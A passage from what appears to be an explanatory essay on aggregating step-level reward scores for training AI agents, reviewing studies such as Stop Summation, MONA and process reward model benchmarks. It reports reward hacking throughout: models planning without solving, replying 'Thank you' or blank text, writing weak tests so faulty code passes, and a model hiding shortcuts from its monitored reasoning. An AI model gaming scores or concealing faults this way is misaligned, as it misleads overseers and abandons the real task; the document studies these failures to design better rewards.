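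But how much a lie reveals about an assistant is a different question from how much it harmed the buyer. A rater who prefers C to B may only be predicting that the assistant in C will behave better in future. Developers who want to score the run should therefore ask raters about the run and the assistant separately.

Later information can also change what an earlier act appears to have been. Kim, Theriault and colleagues (2022) found a "positivity bias" in how people revised their moral impressions after receiving such information, partly because it led them to attribute behaviour to outside causes. The asymmetry in Klein and O'Brien's experiments may therefore not hold when someone learns that an apparent lie was an honest error. For a trajectory, such information is a reason to correct the earlier step's score, but not to give later steps more weight.

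### What reward models learn from these judgements

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues trained agents on people's choices between short video clips of behaviour. They assumed that the probability of someone preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the rewards in each clip. If the reward for a message doesn't depend on its position, trajectories B and C have the same sum, and the formula predicts that people will choose each half the time. A consistent preference for C would look like an error, or would push the model to change the rewards of particular messages.

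W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* (2022). They suggested that people compare clips by *regret*, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. When the outcome of each action is certain and there is no discounting, the regret of a clip is

V(s₀) − (r₁ + … + rₙ + V(sₙ)),

where V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can still obtain from state s. Suppose a delivery robot is five steps from a door and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes three steps towards the door, and in another it takes three steps away. Both clips have a sum of −3, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 6. In a simulated delivery task, Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did.

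If people judge clips by regret, they have a good reason to care how a clip ends, because the final state affects what can happen next. The term V(sₙ) scores that state, as the end-state score F does for the water agent. This reason doesn't apply to the cold-water experiment, because both trials ended with the hand out of the water.

If raters give endings extra weight without such a reason, an additive reward model can learn badly wrong penalties for early steps. Suppose every conversation about a house has four answers to the buyer's questions followed by a closing message. Raters weight each answer at 0.1 and the closing message at 0.6, while a fair average would weight all five at 0.2 each. The table compares the penalties the model learns with those it should learn.

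| Fault | Drop in honesty score | Learned penalty | Penalty under equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A lie in one answer | 0.9 to 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| An evasive closing message | 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.08 |

The lie about the house should carry more than twice the penalty of the evasive closing message, but the model learns to penalize it less than half as much. An agent trained on these rewards would tell two such lies to avoid sending one evasive closing message. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters wouldn't help, because the model already predicts their choices correctly. The same problem could affect the value systems that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn from comparisons of trajectories.

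The error depends on answers always coming early and closings always coming last. If developers cut the conversations at random points, so that each kind of message is equally often the last one a rater sees, the extra weight roughly averages out. They could also fit the model with a separate weight for the last position, then remove that weight before training the agent. But removing it would be wrong if raters marked down the ending because the buyer still believed a lie. Developers can test for this by varying what the buyer believes at the end while keeping the last message the same.

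Changing the question may be easier. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) brought people's choices closer to a chosen model by showing them the quantities it uses, training them to follow it, and rewording the question. Similarly, Scharbert and colleagues found that asking for an average removed the influence of single moments. Developers who have already chosen a rule can use these methods to get cleaner data. But once they have taught raters to add up the steps, they can't cite the raters' choices as evidence that adding is right.

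## What experiments show when models are selected and trained under different rules

The most direct tests of aggregation rules use language models that solve problems in written steps. Researchers can score each step of a solution, combine the scores in several ways, and count how often each rule selects a correct answer. They can also train one copy of a model on the sum of its step scores and another on the minimum, then compare what the two learn to do.

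The scores come from a *process reward model*, a model trained to score each step of another model's reasoning or work. Most of the studies use mathematics problems, and a step is usually a paragraph of the solution. The standard way to select an answer is *best-of-N*. A language model writes N solutions to the same problem, the process reward model scores every step, and an aggregation rule combines each solution's scores into one number. The solution with the highest number becomes the answer.

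These scores measure whether a step is correct, or how likely it is to lead to the right answer, not whether it is honest or fair. Findings that follow from the arithmetic should still apply to values, because a sum of positive scores grows with the number of steps whatever the scores measure. Findings about which rule selects the most right answers may not apply. One false step can ruin a whole proof, so a solution may be about as good as its weakest step, but a candid answer about the boiler doesn't become false because the assistant lied about the roof. Researchers can also use an answer key to check which rule did better in mathematics, but they have no such key for honesty.

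### Selecting the best of several solutions

A process reward model is trained on examples of scored steps. For the dataset PRM800K, which OpenAI researchers released in 2023, people marked each step of the solutions. *Monte Carlo estimation*, a cheaper method, has a language model finish the solution several times from a given step and scores the step by how many attempts reach the right answer.

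Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the two kinds of score need different rules. Two hypothetical solutions show why.

| Meaning of the scores | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This step is correct | 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Success is likely from here | 0.30, 0.50, 0.90, 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

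In the upper row, the third step is probably wrong. If errors are independent, the product is the chance that all four steps are correct. The minimum also reflects the likely error, but the last score does not. In the lower row, no step is wrong. The problem was hard, so success was unlikely at the start and became more likely with each good step. The minimum would penalize the solution for the problem's difficulty, and the product would count the same doubt several times. The last score is the best guide because it reflects everything the model has written.

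To test this, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to every problem in seven test sets. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers for three of their process reward models, all built from the same base model.

| Source of the training scores | Last | Product | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People marked each step | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Monte Carlo estimation | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
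| Monte Carlo estimation, kept only where a language-model judge agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

The reasoning about what the scores mean is sound, but these results support it only weakly. The pattern fits, but the differences are mostly about a point. The advantage of the last score also disappears when a larger model writes the solutions, where the Monte Carlo scorer gets 69.3 with the last score, 69.5 with the product and 69.4 with the minimum. Three other Monte Carlo scorers in the same tests did slightly or clearly worse with the last score than with the product. The quality of the scorer mattered more than the rule, since a simple vote among the eight answers got 66.2, which beats the first two scorers under every rule.

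*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) compared using the last step's score with multiplying the scores of all the steps. The scorer was trained without human labels or an answer key. Each score is meant to indicate whether a step is correct, so the product should have done better. Across four language models, the last score averaged 40.7, 57.6, 24.7 and 42.1, and the product averaged 40.6, 57.8, 23.7 and 42.1. Results on individual tests varied between random seeds by as much as these differences.

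The scorer's instructions say to treat every step after an error as incorrect too, which may explain why the last score did so well. A low score early on should lead to a low score at the end. An honesty scorer that followed this rule would give all five messages in trajectory C a 0, because C opens with a lie. The minimum, the average and the last score would then agree, but only because the rule disregards any honesty after the lie.

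*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules on problems that include diagrams and tables. Its main rule is the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any step scores close to 0. The table shows the percentage of right answers when one model wrote eight solutions to each problem. It also shows the scores that each rule would give trajectories B and C if the lie counts as the only error.

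| Rule | Right answers | B (lie last) | C (lie first) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Position of the first error, as a share of the length | 41.3 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Share of steps that are correct | 41.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Points for unbroken streaks of correct steps | 40.7 | 9 points | 9 points |
| More weight on later steps | 39.5 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

A single solution taken without selection scored 32.8. The worst selection rule raised this by 6.7 points, and the best scored only 2.2 points higher than the worst. The rules ranked in the same order with a larger model, from 46.8 for the geometric mean down to 44.0 for the late weights. This is mild evidence against weighting late steps more heavily in mathematics, even though those steps contain the answer.

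The rule based on the first error came second despite an obvious flaw. As Wang and colleagues define it, a solution whose only mistake is in its last step gets the same perfect score as one without mistakes. The rule would work very badly in the house sale, where it would give trajectory B a perfect score. The near-tie in the table shows that a best-of-N test can reveal little about whether a rule is reasonable.

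Outside mathematics the evidence is thinner. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the minimum, the last score and the average on college-level questions in 14 subjects, including law and philosophy, and found that the minimum helped most overall. Scorers trained on mathematics helped little in other subjects. In law, a vote among 16 answers was right 35.9% of the time. Weighting the votes with a good mathematics scorer raised this to 36.3%, and weighting them with a scorer trained on all 14 subjects raised it to 43.9%. Since scorers trained to recognise correct mathematical reasoning transfer so poorly to law, we shouldn't expect them to recognise an evasive message to a house buyer.

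### When the answer key rewards the wrong rule

Best-of-N tests count a selection as a success if the final answer is right, even if the reasoning is wrong. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with right answers and found that a substantial share contained mistakes, especially on harder problems. A scorer that rejects these solutions because of their mistakes can therefore do worse on the test.

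Which of two scorers did better depended on the task. The one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo examples selected right answers 65.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on 264,000 human-marked examples. When the task was to find the first mistake in a solution, the scorer trained on human-marked examples got 56.5 out of 100 and the Monte Carlo scorer got 40.1.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, identify one cause. A capable model sometimes repairs a mistake when it completes a partial solution, so Monte Carlo estimation tends to place the first error later than it is. They correct for this before training, then score each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Their scorer selected right answers 70.1% of the time, the same as another scorer trained on more than seven times as many examples. So researchers can still use the minimum with Monte Carlo scores if they first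 make those scores more like judgements of correctness.

When a scorer has learned to predict right answers, the minimum step score can also reflect the answer instead of the worst step. For four of the process reward models that Zhang and colleagues examined, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions.

The same thing could happen with honesty if evaluators checked their rules against outcomes. Suppose they counted a run as good when the buyer completed the purchase and had no complaints within a month. An assistant that lied about the roof would pass if the weather stayed dry, and the evaluators would prefer whichever rule penalized the lie least. To compare how well rules score honesty, they need people to judge the assistant's conduct itself.

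### Training on the sum and on the minimum

Training, unlike selection, changes the model, so the model can learn to exploit the scoring rule. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on scores from a process reward model trained on PRM800K. They compared the usual rule, which sums the scores, with one close to taking the minimum.

For the sum, each step's return is the total of its own score and all later scores. For the minimum, they first multiply every score by a weight:

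weighted score of step i = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T)).

The weights add up to one and are larger for lower scores. The temperature T controls how much larger. As T approaches 0, the weight on the worst step approaches one and the total approaches the minimum score. When T is very large, the weights are nearly equal and the total is close to the average. Trajectory A scores 0.65 at any temperature because all its messages score the same. Trajectory B scores 0.56 with T = 1 and almost exactly 0 with T = 0.1. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1 in training.

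Unlike the average and the minimum, this formula can give a lower total when a good step improves, because that step then gets less weight relative to the worse ones. With T = 0.1, two steps scored 0.5 and 0.7 give a total of 0.524. If the better step rises to 0.9, the total falls to 0.507. The effect is usually small, but an ordered weighted average would avoid this flaw.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a solution from a training run. The first three steps describe how to approach the problem, and the other six contain the attempted solution. Negative scores mark incorrect steps, and the right-hand column uses T = 1.

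| Step | Score | Return under the sum | Return under the weighted rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
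| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Leaving aside some adjustments, training makes a step more likely if its return is positive and less likely if its return is negative. Under the sum, the model therefore learns to plan more and solve less. Under the weighted rule, every step becomes less likely, and the probability of the first incorrect step falls the most.

With T close to 0, every step up to and including the worst one gets the minimum score as its return, and every later step gets 0. On a scale from −1 to +1, where a lie scores −1, all five messages in trajectory B would get −1, including the four candid ones. In trajectory C, the opening lie would get −1 and the candid messages 0. Cheng and colleagues reason that the steps before the worst one helped cause it, which is often true in mathematics but less plausible for a candid answer about the boiler. Penalizing that answer does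 less damage if the model writes several versions of the conversation and the same answer also appears in versions without a lie. The recursive method of Tang and colleagues would give the messages after the lie their own return instead of 0.

The training used about 8,000 mathematics problems. In some runs, the model also earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, either on every problem or on a random tenth of them. The table gives the average score on five sets of competition problems for a model with seven billion parameters.

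| Training signal | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No further training | 39.5 |
| Sum of step scores, after 80 updates | about 30 |
| Checked answers only | 48.3 |
| Minimum of step scores | 49.3 |
| Minimum, plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

Training on the sum collapsed at the 25th update, with or without checked answers. Training on the minimum was stable for more than 200 updates and needed only about 30% as many updates as training on checked answers alone to reach the same accuracy. Results were similar for two other models, where training on the minimum scored 1.8 points higher than training on checked answers in one case and 0.3 points lower in the other.

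Most of the rise from 49.3 to 53.3 comes from one of the five tests, a set of 40 contest problems, where the score rose from 60.0 to 82.5. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which makes any method whose results go up and down during training look better. The collapse under the sum is much larger than any of these differences and is the most important result in the paper.

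But the paper compared only the sum and the minimum, so it doesn't show that only the minimum fixes the problem. Nearly every competent step scored close to 1, so a model could raise its total by writing more of them. A defender of the sum would recommend subtracting a neutral level from each score, which might have prevented some of the damage.

### Three ways to game the scores

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which their models earned high scores without solving problems.

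Under the sum, models learned to *plan without solving*. They wrote confident steps about how to approach the problem and never carried them out.

Other models learned to put everything into a single enormous step, which a process reward model can't check in parts. This happened when the researchers subtracted the average step score of the model's other attempts from the score of every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two solutions both total 0.6. A ten-step solution loses 1.0 and ends up at −0.4, but a one-step solution loses 0.1 and ends up at 0.5. Subtracting the average in a way that doesn't depend on the number of steps solved the problem.

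When the lowest step score determined the score of the whole response, models trained on step scores alone eventually stopped writing solutions. From about the 270th update, they replied with phrases such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or left the answer blank. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented it.

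The nine-step solution in the table above shows that the minimum did not remove the incentive to stop early. If the model had stopped after its three planning steps, those steps would have kept the same scores.

| Rule | All nine steps | Planning steps only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2.54 | 2.71 |
| Average | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | −0.70 | 0.75 |

The solution that solves nothing scores highest under all three rules, and by the widest margin under the minimum. The minimum changed how credit was given to steps within each run, which delayed the model's discovery that doing almost nothing scores well. Under the minimum, another step can never raise the score, so short runs are safest. An assistant trained on its lowest honesty score might learn to reply "Thank you for your message" without answering the buyer's questions.

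The missing part is a score for the state an agent leaves behind, like the term F. In mathematics, checking the final answer provides this score. In the house sale, the evaluator would have to find out whether the buyer ended up correctly informed.

Checking answers has its own risks. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and training collapsed at the 365th update. The model had begun to produce long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct, and this behavior became dominant within five updates. Using a filter to deny reward to repetitive solutions didn't help much, because the model began to produce kinds of repetition that the filter couldn't detect.

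### A partial replication

Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the training under the minimum with three random seeds for each set-up. They used two process reward models built from the same language model, one trained on the human marks in PRM800K and the other on the language model's own judgement of where the first mistake was.

With the human-marked scorer, the minimum was less robust than *Stop Summation* had suggested. Every model eventually gamed it by writing blank or nearly blank replies, which scored about 0.65. One model started gaming it in fewer than 50 updates, while a smaller one took several hundred. Using checked answers on a tenth of the problems didn't prevent the gaming, which in one run started earlier with them than without.

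Part of the difference may come from how the two groups trained. When using step scores alone, Gadetsky and colleagues changed the model by up to twice as much in each update, which could have made the gaming start earlier. This difference in training can't explain why checked answers failed, because both groups used the same setting in those runs.

With the other scorer, two of the three models finished all 532 updates without any sign of gaming the scores. The smallest model averaged about 47% on three tests, four percentage points more than when it trained on checked answers. The other model began gaming the scores around the 100th update, but in a milder way. Asked to solve |2n − 7| = 3, it correctly explained that there were two cases and stopped. That single step scored 0.99, and solving the equation could only have lowered the minimum step score.

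To find out why the scorers differed, Gadetsky and colleagues trained another scorer using the same method as for the human-marked one, but with marks from the scorer that had held up better. With this new scorer, the model stopped giving blank replies and instead wrote its whole solution as one long step. The kind of gaming therefore seems to depend mainly on the marks, and less on how the scorer is trained.

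None of these experiments used the sum, so they provide no evidence for or against its early collapse. They show that the same rule can fail almost immediately with one scorer and last to the end of training with another. A developer who wants to train an honest assistant should therefore put at least as much effort into the scorer as into choosing between the minimum and the average.

### Rules that reward long or short runs

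The gaming under the sum and the minimum depended heavily on the number of steps in a run. An agent that can choose how many steps to take will pick a number that raises its score under the rule. Suppose every step deserves 0.8 and, as in the earlier example of noisy scores, the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the expected scores for runs of five and ten steps.

| Rule | Five steps | Ten steps | What training encourages |
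| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 4.00 | 8.00 | More steps |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | No change |
| Last score | 0.80 | 0.80 | No change |
| Minimum | 0.68 | 0.65 | Fewer steps |
| Product | 0.33 | 0.11 | Far fewer steps |

*SeekJudge* (2026) averages the step scores so that a run doesn't score higher just for being longer. This is sensible if the agent would otherwise add pointless searches or messages, but it works only when the extra steps are as good as the rest. If a task gets harder as it goes on, an agent trained on the average can still raise its score by stopping early, as the planning steps showed, or by padding a poor run with easy steps.

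Averaging the score over steps also dilutes each fault, so training on the average would discourage the same lie only a tenth as strongly in a run of fifty messages as in a run of five. Weighting each message by its share of the buyer's questions, as described earlier, keeps extra messages from diluting a lie.

### Scoring a step by where it leads

All of these methods adjust how later scores affect earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) remove that influence in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer, either a person or a model, scores each step on how good it is and where it seems likely to lead. Training then raises each step's score separately, so what actually happens later doesn't affect the reward for an earlier step.

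In one experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. With ordinary training, the model can earn a reward by writing tests so easy that a faulty program passes them. No single step looks very bad, but together the steps defeat the purpose of testing. Under MONA, the overseer judges the tests when the model writes them, and weak tests earn no extra reward if the program later passes them. They found that this prevented the multi-step gaming that ordinary training produced.

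MONA differs from taking the best-looking step each time, which failed badly in the water experiment. The score in that experiment described only the next state. A MONA overseer could approve a delivery that makes the distribution of water less equal for an hour, because the overseer foresees that the village will need the water by evening.

Under MONA, however, the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. If a step looks useless to the overseer but later works well, that success doesn't make the agent more likely to repeat it. The method also depends on the overseer recognising the start of a bad plan. Suppose the assistant tells the buyer in its first message that the house is "in the condition you would expect for its age", and later uses that phrase to avoid admitting the leak. Scoring the sequence by its minimum would eventually penalise the first message along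 with the evasion, but MONA would penalise the first message only if the overseer foresaw how the assistant would use it.

This trade-off may be acceptable for values, because an assistant doesn't need to discover forms of honesty that people can't recognise. Under MONA, a trajectory score is still useful for comparing finished runs and checking whether the overseer's forecasts were right, but the agent never trains on it.

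### Penalties on what a model admits

Any rule that uses step scores depends on the scorer recognizing bad steps. A model can satisfy the rule by behaving better or by making its bad steps harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

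Google didn't compare aggregation rules, so we can only infer whether a worst-step rule would make this problem worse. Suppose a model writes ten steps of reasoning. Nine score 0.9, and the tenth, where the model says it will take a shortcut, scores 0.1. If the model takes the shortcut without saying so, the tenth step looks ordinary and scores 0.8.

| Rule | Shortcut admitted | Shortcut hidden | Gain from hiding |
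| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 8.20 | 8.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.70 |

Hiding the shortcut raises the score ten times as much under the minimum as under the average. The gain under the sum is as large as under the minimum, but a model trained on the sum could instead make up the loss with one extra step scored at 0.9. A model trained on the average would need seventy such steps. Under the minimum, extra good steps wouldn't help, so the model can raise its score only by avoiding the shortcut or hiding it. Scoring by the minimum therefore probably strengthens the incentive to hide a run's only serious fault.

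Scoring by the minimum can also weaken the incentive to hide faults when there are several. If the model admits two shortcuts that each score 0.1, hiding one of them leaves the minimum at 0.1, while the average still rises by 0.07. A model trained on the minimum would have to hide both at once to gain anything, and training may take longer to find that strategy. The minimum also gives the model a strong reason not to take the shortcut at all, since an honest step at 0.9 scores higher than a hidden shortcut at 0.8. Which habit the model learns will depend on how often it tries each one and on whether the shortcut brings some other reward, such as finishing the task.

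The size of the incentive matters less if the model can't affect what the scorer sees. A log of deleted files or sent messages records what an agent did whether or not the agent mentions it. Google gives the Gemini result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers who want to train on the worst step can follow the same policy by using the lowest score among the logged actions and excluding the model's stated reasons.
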